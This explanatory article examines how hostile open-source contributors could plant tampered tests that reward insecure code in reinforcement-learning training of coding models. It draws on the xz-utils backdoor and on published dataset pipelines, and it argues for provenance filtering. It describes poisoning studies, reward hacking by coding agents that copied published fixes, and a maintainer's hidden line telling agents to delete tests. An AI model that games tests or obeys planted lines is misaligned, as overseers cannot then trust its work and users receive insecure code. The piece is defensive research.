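# Tampered tests from open-source repositories in the training of coding models: the risk from patient malicious contributors, and filtering by provenance

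## How tests from public repositories become training rewards

Developers train coding models, which are language models that write and repair software, partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of the tasks come from public repositories, where open-source projects keep their code and the full history of its changes. The scores come from automated tests written by the projects' own contributors, so anyone who gets a test into such a project may influence what a model learns. A hostile contributor could spend months or years earning a project's trust, as the attacker behind the 2024 backdoor in the compression software xz-utils did, and then add tests that reward insecure code. One defence is to choose training tasks by their provenance, the record of who wrote a piece of data, who approved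 it and when.

As of December 2026, no one is known to have planted a test in a public repository to influence a model's training. The concern is based on how developers build training sets, on experiments with related systems, and on incidents in open-source software where the people responsible had other aims.

### From a bug report to a training task

In an invented example, a small Python library that reads tables from text files loses the last row whenever a file does not end with a line break. A user notices and opens issue #212, a public ticket on the project's GitHub page. A volunteer fixes the faulty condition by changing four lines in `reader.py`. He also adds a test to `tests/test_reader.py` that reads a three-row file with no final line break and checks that three rows come back. He submits both changes together as a pull request, a proposed change to the repository, and writes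 "fixes #212" in the description. A maintainer, one of the people with the right to accept changes, reviews the pull request and merges it, which closes the issue.

Months later, a company assembling training data downloads the project's history. It follows a method that originated in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of real programming problems for evaluating language models. The SWE-bench program keeps a pull request if a maintainer merged it, it resolves an issue (indicated by text like "fixes #212"), and it edits a file whose path contains a word such as "test". The program then splits the change by file path. Edits to test files become the test patch, and all other edits become the reference patch, which many papers call the gold patch. The issue's text becomes the problem statement, excluding anything people wrote after the volunteer's first commit, because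 later discussion might give away the answer.

The company still has to show that the task works. It installs the library, as it stood just before the pull request, in a container, which is an isolated software environment with the right versions of everything the library needs. A program applies the test patch and runs the tests, then applies the reference patch and runs them again. Suppose the test file now holds 31 tests. The new test fails on the first run and passes on the second, while the other 30 pass both times. The new test is a fail-to-pass test, and its changed result confirms that the bug existed and that the volunteer's four lines removed it. The other 30 are pass-to-pass tests, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes as a check that a change has not broken unrelated functions. Jimenez and colleagues discard any candidate without at least one fail-to-pass test.

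What remains is a short record. In the SWE-bench format its main fields look like this:

| Field | What it holds | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| `repo`, `base_commit` | The project and its exact state before the fix | The library, one step before the merge |
| `problem_statement` | The text of the issue | The report of the missing row |
| `patch` | The reference patch | Four changed lines in `reader.py` |
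| `test_patch` | The tests from the same pull request | The new three-row test |
| `FAIL_TO_PASS` | Tests that the fix turns from failing to passing | 1 test |
| `PASS_TO_PASS` | Tests that pass before and after | 30 tests |
| `pull_number`, `created_at` | The number and date of the pull request | The volunteer's submission |

No field records who wrote the tests or which maintainer merged them. The pull request number can be used to find both if the project's page still exists. Jimenez and colleagues keep copies of the repositories in case the originals change. These copies include the commit history but not the issues and pull requests, where any discussion of the change took place.

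### Tests as rewards

In training, the model receives the problem statement and the codebase inside the container, but not the new test. It reads files, runs commands and edits code until it decides it has finished. A program then applies the test patch and runs the listed tests. The reward is one if all 31 pass and zero if any fails. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of reinforcement learning experiments, describes this arrangement for a model with 14 billion parameters and about 280 SWE-bench tasks. The model typically makes several attempts at each task, and training raises the probability of those that scored above the group's average.

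Researchers call this kind of score a verifiable reward because a program computes it, rather than a person judging the work. It costs little, and anyone can rerun the tests and get the same answer. But "verifiable" applies only to the computation of the score, and code that passes can still be flawed in ways the tests don't cover. In the example, the tests check whether the last row is returned, but not whether the repair is readable or secure.

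The volunteer who wrote the three-row test therefore wrote part of a model's reward, almost certainly without knowing it. He wanted to keep a bug from returning to a library, and the maintainer reviewed his test with the same purpose in mind. Neither had any reason to consider what a model would learn by passing it. A contributor who does consider this has the same access, and he may not need many tests per task. Jimenez and colleagues report that 40% of their tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests, so in the remaining 60% a single test decides whether the bug counts as fixed.

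### From benchmark to training set

SWE-bench was first built to evaluate models. Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, of which 11,407 met the conditions on merging, issues and tests, and 2,294 remained after the test runs. Claude 2, the best model in their first trials, solved 1.96% of them. They also released a training set of about 19,000 pairs of issues and pull requests from 37 other projects, which did not require tests. The model trained on this set learned to reproduce the reference patches. A hostile contributor to one of those 37 projects could have influenced it through the code of a fix, but a test would have had no direct effect. Tests gained influence over training when developers began rewarding successful runs instead of training models to imitate patches.

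That move created demand for far more tasks than an examination needs. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) automated the recipe to produce training data, with more than 32,000 tasks ready to run in containers. Their pipeline still requires each pull request to add or change tests. It runs the project's full test suite before and after the fix, and repeats the process three times to remove tests with unstable results. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), which documents a family of models from the Chinese developer MiniMax, describes a similar route from merged pull requests to containers and rewards. MiniMax's pipeline also generates several variants of a task from one pull request, for example by adding more bugs, so one contributor's work can end up in several training tasks.

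These pipelines include many checks, mostly to remove broken tasks. For a bug fix, MiniMax treats a task as valid if the reference patch passes the tests. The patch and the tests come from the same pull request, and usually from the same person, so the check catches a test that nobody can pass but not a misleading test whose author supplied a matching fix.

Some developers also revise task descriptions to match the tests, which gives the tests more weight. Issues are often vague, so a competent solution can fail the hidden tests because it relied on a reasonable guess that they do not allow. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, says that its developers add requirements to the task so that the model's implementation agrees with the test patch. MiniMax uses a model to compare descriptions with tests and fill in missing information. Both measures make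 training fairer to the model, but where the issue leaves something unspecified, the test determines what the task requires. If a contributor wrote a misleading test, the task description might therefore be changed to fit it. This risk is an inference, and neither developer reports such a case.

### Weak tests, tampered tests and attacks on the training machine

A weak test accepts wrong solutions by accident. The invented three-row test is weak because it only counts rows. A bad repair that adds an empty row at the end of the table would pass, and the user's data would still be missing. Weak tests are a known problem even in carefully chosen sets. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examines patches for SWE-bench Verified, a hand-filtered subset, and warns that a patch can pass the tests without doing what the project's developers wanted. Weak tests do more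 harm in reinforcement learning than in evaluation, where they inflate a score. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, note that incomplete tests let a model earn full credit without solving the task, and that some kinds of defect show up only as the model improves during training.

Models can also earn rewards in ways that have little to do with the quality of the tests. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that coding agents obtained the published fix for a bug and built their patch from it. This is usually called reward hacking, and it can happen even when whoever wrote the test meant no harm.

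A tampered test is one that somebody wrote or altered on purpose to reward code they want models to produce. It may still be a good test by ordinary standards. If it merely lets insecure code through, it can be identical to a test that a volunteer wrote with no ill intent, differing only in the author's intention. Reading the file will not reveal that intention, which is the main reason to look at contributors and their records. If the tampered test rejects the secure solution, adding more tests, the usual fix for weak tests, will not help, because the secure solution will still fail the tampered one.

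Malicious code that attacks the training machine is a separate risk. Running a project's tests means running code from strangers, which might steal passwords or interfere with the training system. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, includes a mock repository that resembles an ordinary developer toolkit, but some of its modules contain harmful code that runs as soon as another program loads them. The standard protection is to run such code in isolated containers that hold no secrets and have little or no network access. Isolation does not protect against a tampered test, because the test can run and return a result like any other, and the harm comes from how the training procedure uses that result.

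### The indirect evidence

The closest experiment is in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026), which studied three coding agents that rewrite themselves. Each is a program built around a fixed language model that revises its own instructions or tools after seeing its results on a set of benchmark tasks. The researchers supplied a benchmark of five tasks in which code could pass the tests only by switching off certificate checking, which confirms that a program has reached the genuine website and not an impostor. They then gave the revised agents ten ordinary tasks, three times each, where nothing required switching it off.

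The attack worked on two of the agents, SICA and Hyperagents, without substantive changes to them. In every reported run on the poisoned benchmark, they wrote themselves instructions to disable the check, and all 30 of their solutions to the ordinary tasks then disabled it. After runs on a clean version of the benchmark, none of the 30 solutions did. The attack worked on the third agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, only after the researchers changed one of its internal prompts, and then with only one of the three language models they tried. Contamination often persisted through further rounds of self-improvement on clean tasks.

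This is good evidence that test results can carry an insecure habit from one set of tasks to another, but weaker evidence about training models. Roesner and Kohno's agents changed the instructions and tools around a model, while reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Their attacker also controlled the entire benchmark, whereas a contributor to an open-source project would more likely supply a few tasks among thousands. The researchers found in early trials that the most effective benchmarks forced the insecure choice, although they had hoped a benchmark could spread the flaw without requiring it. This is encouraging for defenders, because a test that forces the insecure choice fails ordinary secure code, and a builder can look for that.

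Experiments on poisoned training data more directly address effects on model weights, although most do not use test-based rewards. Related work such as *Malice in Agentland* (2025) studies backdoors (behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present) that enter AI agents through their supply chain.

Some evidence about motive comes from a trusted maintainer who used a testing tool against AI systems. On 25 May 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a testing library for Java, released a version that added a hidden line to the output of test runs, telling AI coding agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. According to Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026), the maintainer did this on purpose, and nobody had broken in. *protestware for coding agents* (2026) adds that the release notes strongly discouraged using the new version with coding agents,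 and that a user found the line two days after release. The line targeted agents working on people's projects, and nothing suggests an attempt to reach a training set.

Others have targeted training itself by different means. Futurism's *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* describes a campaign from January 2026 that offers website owners links to faulty code for AI companies' web crawlers to collect. Its organisers say they want to damage AI systems. The security company Lakera reports that hidden prompts in code comments on GitHub poisoned a fine-tuned DeepSeek model. This account is second-hand, and Lakera has a commercial interest because it sells protection. The case also involves comments, which tests do not score.

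It is hard to say how reassuring the lack of a known case is. Most developers of leading models do not publish the tasks they train on, and a tampered test would be one among thousands of legitimate ones in a project's history, so an attempt could easily have gone unnoticed. Perhaps nobody has thought the effort worthwhile, either. An attacker who has earned the trust of a widely used project can attack its users directly, which is much more certain to work than planting a test that may never enter a training set.

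## The xz-utils backdoor as the reference case

Many Linux programs load liblzma, the compression library in xz-utils. Between 2021 and 2024, a contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on xz-utils, became its second maintainer, and then released a version containing a hidden way into servers. The code for this backdoor was in the project's test directory, inside files that looked like ordinary test data. That makes xz-utils the natural comparison for tampered tests, but the tests served a different purpose in that attack than they would in training.

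### Two years of useful work

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) records that Jia Tan sent a first patch to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021. It added a settings file for text editors. More small patches followed, and on 7 February 2022 Lasse Collin, who had maintained xz-utils since 2009, merged the first commit with Jia Tan's email address. On 10 June he merged the first commit with Jia Tan's full name, which created tests for some of the library's hardware functions.

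The same person or group also contributed to another project, libarchive. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), point to a November 2021 change that replaced a text-printing function with a less secure one. Libarchive's maintainers merged it without noticing anything odd. Lins and colleagues could not tell whether it was connected to the later attack.

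Pressure on Collin began in the spring of 2022. On 22 April an account named Jigar Kumar complained that one of Jia Tan's patches had not been merged, although Collin had already accepted four others. On 19 May a second account, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. The complaints grew harsher in June. Collin explained that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby project, and Ens suggested that he hand part of it to someone else. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

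Cox thinks these accounts were probably fakes (sock puppets) created to make Collin give up control. The journalist Brian Krebs had noticed that many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else online, even in leaked databases. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) studied the project's commits, emails and GitHub records and counted eight new people on the mailing list during this phase, six of whom were active in no other phase. The evidence is circumstantial, and nobody has publicly established who ran the accounts or whether Jia Tan was one person.

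By 30 December 2022, fourteen months after the first patch, Jia Tan was merging changes directly into the repository. Przymus and Durieux find that most of the attacker's work over the years was documentation and translations rather than program code. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's changes, answered users' questions and announced releases, and so gradually took over much of Collin's work.

Some of the work in 2023 prepared for the backdoor. In March Jia Tan became the contact for xz at OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds open-source programs malformed input to find errors. In June an account named Hans Jansen supplied patches that let liblzma choose between versions of a function when a program starts. The backdoor later used that moment to take control. In July Jia Tan had the feature disabled in the OSS-Fuzz builds, saying it was incompatible with one of the error checkers. Cox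 acknowledges that the patches and the July change could each have been innocent on their own.

Collin later reviewed the project's commits one by one and published his notes on the Tukaani website, the home of xz. He dates the first commit that prepared for the backdoor to January 2024. Jia Tan added the test files that held the backdoor on 23 February and released version 5.6.0 on 24 February. The backdoor caused errors on some systems, and version 5.6.1, released on 9 March, contained a repaired copy. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, reported the backdoor privately on 28 March and publicly on 29 March.

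The accounts disagree about several details. Przymus and Durieux describe Jia Tan's second patch as a change to the test framework, while Cox describes it as a fix to a build problem, sent on 29 November 2021. Either way, the June 2022 commit in the repository shows the attacker's early interest in tests. The date of Jia Tan's first release matters more, because the attack eventually depended on control of releases. Przymus and Durieux put it in December 2022, and Cox puts it in March 2023, with version 5.4.2. Collin says that Jia Tan signed the 5.4.2 entry in the repository but that he built the files people downloaded himself. Jia Tan's own release files in that series began with 5.4.3, and Collin found nothing malicious in Jia Tan's files before 5.6.0. Przymus and Durieux also say the whole operation lasted 2.6 years, but their start and end dates are about two years and five months apart.

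### Test data as a hiding place

A compression library has to open valid archives correctly and reject damaged ones without crashing, so the xz repository holds a directory of test files of both kinds, with names that begin with "good" or "bad". Two of the files that Jia Tan added on 23 February, `bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz` and `good-large_compressed.lzma`, contained the backdoor in disguised form.

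Reviewers had little reason to open the test files, and opening them would have revealed little. A review page shows each new line of a program file, but a compressed binary file has no readable lines, and one labelled "corrupt" is supposed to look wrong. A reviewer could have asked for the program that generated the file, but this would have gone against custom at xz. Long before Jia Tan arrived, the directory's README had explained that people had made many of the files by hand with a byte editor, so there was "no better 'source code' than the files themselves".

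The files did nothing on their own. The attacker activated them through the release archives, the packages that a maintainer puts together for each new version. Release archives normally include some generated build scripts that are missing from the repository. Jia Tan's archives for 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 included an altered copy of one such script, `build-to-host.m4`. Malka notes that the alterations, which had comments explaining them, might look harmless.

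When someone used the archive to build a Debian or Red Hat style package on 64-bit Linux, the altered script decoded the "bad" test file into a second script, which extracted compiled code from the "good" file and linked it into liblzma. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, suggests that the restriction to package builds was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

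The target was OpenSSH, the software through which administrators log in to most Linux servers. OpenSSH does not itself use liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify its server program to notify systemd, the program that manages services, when it has started. This modification used systemd's library, which loaded liblzma. Once loaded, the backdoor replaced a function used to check login keys. Whoever held a particular private key could then run commands on the machine without logging in.

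Freund wrote that no tests used these files in version 5.6.0. Collin points out that the project's test script selects files by name pattern, so any file added to the directory automatically gets a decompression test. These statements can both be true, since no test mentioned the new files by name. In March Jia Tan added a test that named the "bad" file, and Collin counts that commit as part of the backdoor. The test may have been meant to give the file an obvious reason to exist.

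The test script checked whether xz could decompress these files, and its results were correct. It did not pass bad code or fail good code, so these were not tampered tests in the sense that matters for training. The attacker used the test directory as storage, and the attack did not depend on the test results.

### How Freund found it

In the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), Freund called it a myth that a half-second delay in his logins started his investigation. The delay was real. In his disclosure, a failed login took 0.299 seconds with the clean library and 0.807 seconds with the backdoored one.

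Freund was measuring the speed of a new PostgreSQL feature, and the difference he was looking for was so small that the machine had to be otherwise idle. But internet scanners kept trying to log in, as they do everywhere, and the OpenSSH server was using a surprising amount of processor time to reject them. He ran a profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time. It traced much of the work to liblzma but could not identify the functions responsible, which was odd because he had installed the information needed to identify them. The backdoor switched itself off under many test conditions, but he could later tell quickly whether it was active by the extra half second it added to logins.

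Commenting as andresfreund (2024) in *A backdoor in xz*, Freund said the discovery had "required a lot of coincidences". A web browser running in the background would have hidden the spikes. He had also turned off the processor's temporary speed boost to get steadier measurements, which made the spikes last longer. He had met the backdoor once before, in late February, when an automated PostgreSQL test began to fail with a memory error involving the new library. He had no time to work through the obscure build code, so he suppressed the warning and hoped the next version would fix it. He doubts that he would have succeeded the second time if he had not remembered that failure.

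The attacker may have been in a hurry, too. In January, people had discussed having systemd stop loading liblzma, and on 29 February a developer proposed the change. It would have closed the backdoor's route into OpenSSH. Freund suspects that the attacker saw this coming and released the backdoor while it was still slow, which fits the dates, though nobody can confirm it.

Experience as well as luck helped Freund find the backdoor. He said on the podcast Oxide and Friends that he had worked on PostgreSQL for about 15 years, much of it on performance, which he called a good starting point for finding such a problem. Other people had seen symptoms without finding the cause. Red Hat's testers saw memory errors in liblzma from 4 March. The warnings reached Jia Tan, the attacker, who was a trusted maintainer and answered on 8 March with a supposed fix that was only a distraction. The next day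 Jia Tan replaced the two test files, claiming that this would make them easier to reproduce.

By then, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, the code had reached some testing distributions and openSUSE Tumbleweed, a continuously updated version of Linux. Przymus and Durieux know of no case of anyone using the backdoor. Thomas Roccia, a Microsoft security researcher interviewed alongside Freund, wondered how many similar backdoors remain undetected. Xz is limited as a reference case because it is a single attack, and people know about it only because it failed.

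### What carries over to training data

Jia Tan earned trust with real work, and someone planning to plant a tampered test could do the same. Przymus and Durieux count only eight malicious commits. They conclude that even behaviour that looks suspicious in hindsight, such as the time invested, is often impossible to distinguish from a keen and skilled volunteer's. A builder reviewing a contributor's record would face the same difficulty.

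Planting a tampered test could take less time than the xz attack, which took more than two years. Jia Tan needed a maintainer's powers because the altered build script had to go into a release archive without passing through the repository, whereas a test only needs to be merged. Collin merged Jia Tan's first code a little over three months after the first patch. He merged the first tests in June 2022, more than six months before the first sign that Jia Tan could merge changes alone. If those tests had been written to influence a model, the attacker would have needed no further access.

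Trust also spread from one project to another without anyone deciding that it should. Lins and colleagues report that when Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to switch off the feature that the backdoor would need, an automatic check labelled the request "ready to merge". The check had correctly confirmed that Jia Tan had a history of contributions to xz and was one of its listed contacts. A pipeline that accepts a training task because a maintainer merged the pull request relies on similar evidence. It uses the project's decision to trust somebody for a purpose that the project never considered.

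The idea that nobody looks at tests applies less well to training tasks. At xz, the test data escaped inspection, but Collin did read the test code. His notes mention corrections to its style and a memory leak that he fixed in one of Jia Tan's tests within days. A training task usually depends on test code, which anyone can read line by line, so a tampered test would be harder to hide than the xz files were, at least in a project with a maintainer as careful as Collin. But Collin would still have been checking whether the test was good for xz, and a test that accepts both a secure and an insecure solution can be tidy, correct and free of leaks.

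The xz backdoor most closely resembles test tampering in that the attacker had control over both the code and the checks on it. As a maintainer, Jia Tan could merge code, add tests for it and build the releases. As the OSS-Fuzz contact, Jia Tan could also influence which parts of xz that outside service examined. Lins and colleagues cite a Google engineer's explanation that a project's developers alone decide this. In training data, every volunteer who submits a fix with a test supplies both the code and the check on it, so the weakness is more common there than at xz, where Jia Tan had to work for more than a year to reach that position.

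### Where the comparison fails

The xz backdoor was a program that ran on the victim's machine. One copy was enough on any machine with the right processor, operating system and build method, and the attacker could expect the same result on all of them. A tampered test never reaches the victim. It changes the reward for some attempts at one training task, which slightly changes the model's weights, and thousands of other tasks change those weights too. The attacker has to hope that the model picks up a habit strong enough to appear in unrelated work. Roesner and Kohno's experiment with self-revising agents is only indirect evidence that this happens.

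Tampered tests would also give the attacker a less exclusive benefit than the xz backdoor, which only the holder of one private key could use. If a model learned to write insecure code in general, any criminal who found the flaw could exploit it, and any security researcher who found it could report it. That makes the method unattractive to an attacker who wants secret access to particular systems, though it might suit one who only wants software to be easier to break into.

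An attacker could also do little to get a tampered test chosen for a training dataset. In the xz case, the attacker knew which distributions used the library and lobbied them to adopt the new version. Jia Tan emailed a Fedora developer three days after the release of 5.6.0 and filed a request with Ubuntu on 28 March, and the Hans Jansen account asked Debian to update. A dataset builder receives no such requests and probably discards most of what the pipeline collects. Jimenez and colleagues kept about one pull request in 40. The selection rules for many pipelines are public, so a contributor could use them to improve those odds.

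The largest practical difference is that someone who tampers with tests would get much less feedback. Jia Tan could try the backdoor on a private machine before releasing it, then read the bug reports and repair it within two weeks. An attacker who tampered with a test would usually not know whether any developer had used it. He could search a public dataset for his tests or train a small model on them, but he would learn little from either about a large model trained on a private collection. If a new model did write insecure code, he could not easily tell whether his tests had contributed, since models wrote insecure code before anyone thought of this attack. He would have trouble correcting failures he could not see, which is probably one of the better reasons to expect that such attempts, if anyone makes them, will often fail.

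### What a pipeline would have copied

SWE-bench-style pipelines copy the repository, usually with its Git history, and do not normally use release archives. If one had built a training task from xz in early March 2024, it would therefore have copied both test files but missed the altered build script, which existed only in the archives. The test files would have been harmless on a training machine, because the project's test script would only have decompressed them and reported the results.

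Anyone who copies the full history still gets the files. Collin writes on his page of facts about the incident that the project considered rewriting the history to remove them, which would have meant dropping eight commits, but decided not to. He says the main benefit would have been to stop antivirus software from flagging files that can do nothing without the missing script. A builder who scans old repositories for malware may well get such an alert, which does not mean that the training machine is infected.

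After the discovery, Arch Linux began to build xz from the Git repository instead of the release archive, a sensible precaution against a script hidden in the archive. Anyone who closely compared the archive with the repository would also have found the extra lines in the script. Neither measure would help against a tampered test, because the test is in full view in the repository from the start and needs nothing from outside it to take effect. A faithful copy of the repository therefore brings the tampered test into the training set.

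A tampered test would also produce none of the symptoms that exposed the xz backdoor. Freund noticed processor spikes, memory errors and slow logins, all caused by the extra work the backdoor had to do inside a running program. A tampered test can run as fast as other tests and report passes and failures normally. Its effect would appear later, in the trained model, which would write a certain kind of insecure code more often. A small increase would be hard to distinguish from the mistakes models make anyway, so someone would have to look for that particular flaw by comparing the model's code before and after training.

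## Tracing who can write into a training set

Whether a contributor's test enters a training set depends on the rules dataset builders use to choose tasks, and those rules also show whom the builders rely on. SWE-rebench V2 (Badertdinov et al.) is a useful example because it reports how many pull requests remained after each selection step.

| Step | Pull requests left | Repositories left | People who can affect the result |
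|---|---|---|---|
| All collected pull requests | 29,511,758 | 145,306 | Anyone with a GitHub account |
| Changes tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 | The pull request's author |
| Also refers to an issue | 805,598 | 50,797 | The authors of the pull request and the issue |
| Repository is active enough | 583,809 | 21,692 | Users who star the project, maintainers who close issues |
| At least one fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 4,006 | The pull request's author, anyone who edits the build files |
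| Clear issue text | 33,049 | 3,701 | The issue's author |
| Same results in three runs | 32,079 | 3,617 | The tests' author |

About one pull request in 920 becomes a task. Among the 583,809 that met the written conditions, the figure is one in 18.

### Whose word the pipeline relies on

The pipeline starts from GitHub Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub. The conditions on tests and issues remove 97% of the pull requests. But as in SWE-bench, both conditions depend on what the contributor did, so any contributor with good habits meets them without extra effort.

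The pipeline also requires a resolved issue, a permissive project licence and a merged pull request. Merging is the only point where a person responsible for the project has to approve the change. Badertdinov and colleagues describe no rule about who that person must be, or whether the author can merge his own change. The sole maintainer of a small project often does. Such a change meets the condition even if nobody else has read it.

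Repositories in common languages such as Python, Java and Go need at least 25 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) and 15 closed issues. For rarer languages, the thresholds fall to 10 stars and one closed issue. They are meant to save computing time, since each repository takes a lot of computation to prepare and a fifth of the repositories supply about four-fifths of the candidate tasks. The thresholds were not designed for security, and stars are easy to fake. The relaxed thresholds also remove very few repositories. In a breakdown by language, the filter keeps 20% of the Python repositories but all of those in Scala, Julia, C and eight other languages. The breakdown is only a rough guide, because its kept repositories total about 15,100, while the main count is 21,692.

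An AI agent then works out how to install each project and run its tests, with instructions to prefer commands documented in the project's README, build files and automated checks. The agent does this once per repository, on the code as it stood at the most recent task, and the pipeline reuses the result for the repository's other tasks. Someone who edits those files can therefore influence how earlier contributors' tests run. A language model also writes a log parser, a small program that turns a test run's printed output into a list of passes and failures.

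Only about one repository in five gets through this setup, which probably accounts for most of the drop from 583,809 candidates to 41,349. The setup favours projects that are easy to install, regardless of whether the people who run them can be trusted.

After the test runs, three language models (gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2) judge whether the issue is clear enough for someone to implement a solution, and the task stays only if all three agree that it is. The chosen prompt also gives them the reference patch and the test patch. When Badertdinov and colleagues compared this prompt with human annotations of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, it caught about one in ten of the unclear issues (a recall of 0.10). Even a much stricter judge would be assessing the quality of the writing. Anyone can open an issue, including the pull request's author, who could use a second account, and a dishonest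 author has good reason to describe the problem clearly.

In the last stage, a model labels each task with possible defects, such as tests that require function names the issue never mentions, and adds short descriptions of the functions the tests call. Separately, the builders scan for leaked passwords and similar secrets. None of the paper's rules, labels or scans concerns the person who wrote the change or the maintainer who approved it.

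### Selection rules in other pipelines

The same is true of other published pipelines, including much larger ones. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of more than 800,000 tasks that Alibaba's Qwen team applied to its model Qwen3-Max-Thinking. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Scale-SWE, a set of about 100,000 Python tasks. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenSWE, which is also limited to Python and whose containers cost about $891,000 to prepare. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) documents a model from the Chinese company JD.com and covers tasks in 12 programming languages.

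| Collection | Rules about the repository | Rules about the pull request | Size | Rule on who wrote or approved the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues | 12 popular Python projects | Merged, resolves an issue, changes tests | 2,294 tasks | None on the author; any maintainer may approve |
| SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues | 25 stars and 15 closed issues, or 10 and 1 for rarer languages | Merged, resolves an issue, changes tests | 32,079 tasks, 3,617 repositories | None on the author; any maintainer may approve |
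| SWE-Universe, Chen and colleagues | No threshold described | Contains tests, not too large, usually linked to an issue | 807,693 tasks, 52,960 repositories | None described |
| Scale-SWE, Zhao and colleagues | Among the 15,000 most downloaded Python packages, or 500 stars and 5 contributors | Merged into the main branch, passes a model's quality check | About 100,000 tasks, 5,200 repositories | None on the author; any maintainer may approve |
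| OpenSWE, Fu and colleagues | 5 stars | Linked to an issue, changes more than tests | 45,320 tasks, 12,800 repositories | None described |
| *JoyAI-LLM Flash* | More than 10 stars, at least 2 merged pull requests | Clear description, suitable number of changed files | Not stated | None described |

Scale-SWE's minimum of five contributors comes closest to a rule about people. But it applies to the whole project, so a single person could still have written and merged the change that became a task. It also applies only to projects that Zhao and colleagues found through a repository search engine, not to those they found through download counts. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* requires two merged pull requests, which shows that a project accepts changes this way but gives no information about who made them.

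Like the SWE-bench format, OpenSWE's basic data leave out the pull request author's name. Fu and colleagues list four essential fields: the repository, the pull request number, the linked issues and the patch.

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues list merging as a condition. They may have required it without saying so, but a curator should check, because otherwise a task could come from a change that the project's maintainers rejected. These are also only the published methods, and developers may have checks on contributors that they do not describe.

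As datasets have grown, their builders have come to rely on more people. Jimenez and colleagues chose popular projects because these tend to be better maintained and have clearer guidelines for contributors. Someone building a dataset from 12 such projects could find out who runs them and how they review changes. SWE-Universe draws on 52,960 repositories, with an average of about 15 tasks from each, and nobody could check that many by hand. Fu and colleagues use five stars on a repository as a proxy for "community validation", but that is very little evidence of how carefully a maintainer reads a test.

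The people who write the tests also influence training in more than one way. In *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, the developers let AI agents attempt the tasks, keep the attempts that pass the tests, and train the model to imitate them before reinforcement learning begins. Chen and colleagues do something similar on a larger scale, using 500,000 successful attempts that also passed a separate quality filter. A test that accepts the wrong code therefore affects both which examples a model imitates and which of its own attempts earn a reward.

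### Why the fail-to-pass check cannot detect a dishonest author

All six pipelines rely on running tests before and after the change. A task that passes this check has working tests whose results depend on something in the code, and a reference patch that supplies it.

In an SWE-bench-style task, one person usually supplies both the patch and the tests. That person can choose any behaviour, write a patch that produces it and add a test that accepts it. The patch will pass the check, which compares it with the test but compares neither with what the project needed. Jimenez and colleagues write only that changes to test files indicate that the user "likely contributed tests to check whether the issue has been resolved". That is a reasonable assumption about volunteers in general, but running the tests doesn't confirm it in a particular case.

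A dishonest author may even pass the check more often than an honest one. The check removes pull requests with mistakes, such as a missing file or a test that already passed, and someone who expects a pipeline to process his work will take care to avoid them. Repeating the runs does not help, since a test that wrongly accepts insecure code can do so every time.

Pass-to-pass tests provide some independent evidence about a patch when other people wrote them earlier, for their own reasons. A dishonest author cannot easily submit a patch that breaks behaviour those tests cover. This protection can be substantial in a well-tested project, but it depends on whether anyone had already tested the property that the attacker wants to weaken. If no one had, the older tests would all pass and only the new test would determine whether a patch passes. Security properties often go untested, because a project's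 tests mostly check that features work for people who use them as intended.

Ordinary errors show how many flawed tasks can get through. Fu and colleagues describe a task whose issue asks for a check of a full commit identifier, the long string that labels a version of the code, but whose test passes with only the first seven characters. They say such mismatches between issue and pull request are frequent in tasks built from real repositories, and nothing suggests bad intent in this case. When four doctoral students examined 100 random tasks from Scale-SWE, they found 94 valid. If that sample is representative, the full set has about 6,000 flawed tasks, and a tampered test would look like another ordinary error even if someone noticed it.

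Comparing the tests with the problem statement is a weaker check than it seems, because many developers now write the statement from the same pull request that supplied the tests. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from a team that built more than 100,000 task environments, describes using a model to derive the problem description mainly from the reference patch and the requirements mainly from the test patch. The model then discards tasks whose descriptions are unclear or inconsistent. This makes the tasks fairer, but the statement, patch and tests can then all agree because they all come from one person's work.

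Some pipelines use a model to write the tests, which changes what a dishonest contributor can do. In Scale-SWE, an AI agent reads the pull request's title, description and code changes, explores the repository and writes the tests itself, so the contributor's own test file no longer decides the reward directly. But the builders keep a task only if the new tests pass with the reference patch, which is the contributor's code. If that code is insecure, any test that rejects it for that reason will fail the check, and the agent will have to write a different one. The contributor therefore still has much influence over what the tests can check, even without controlling their exact wording. This follows from the pipeline's design, and nobody has reported measuring it.

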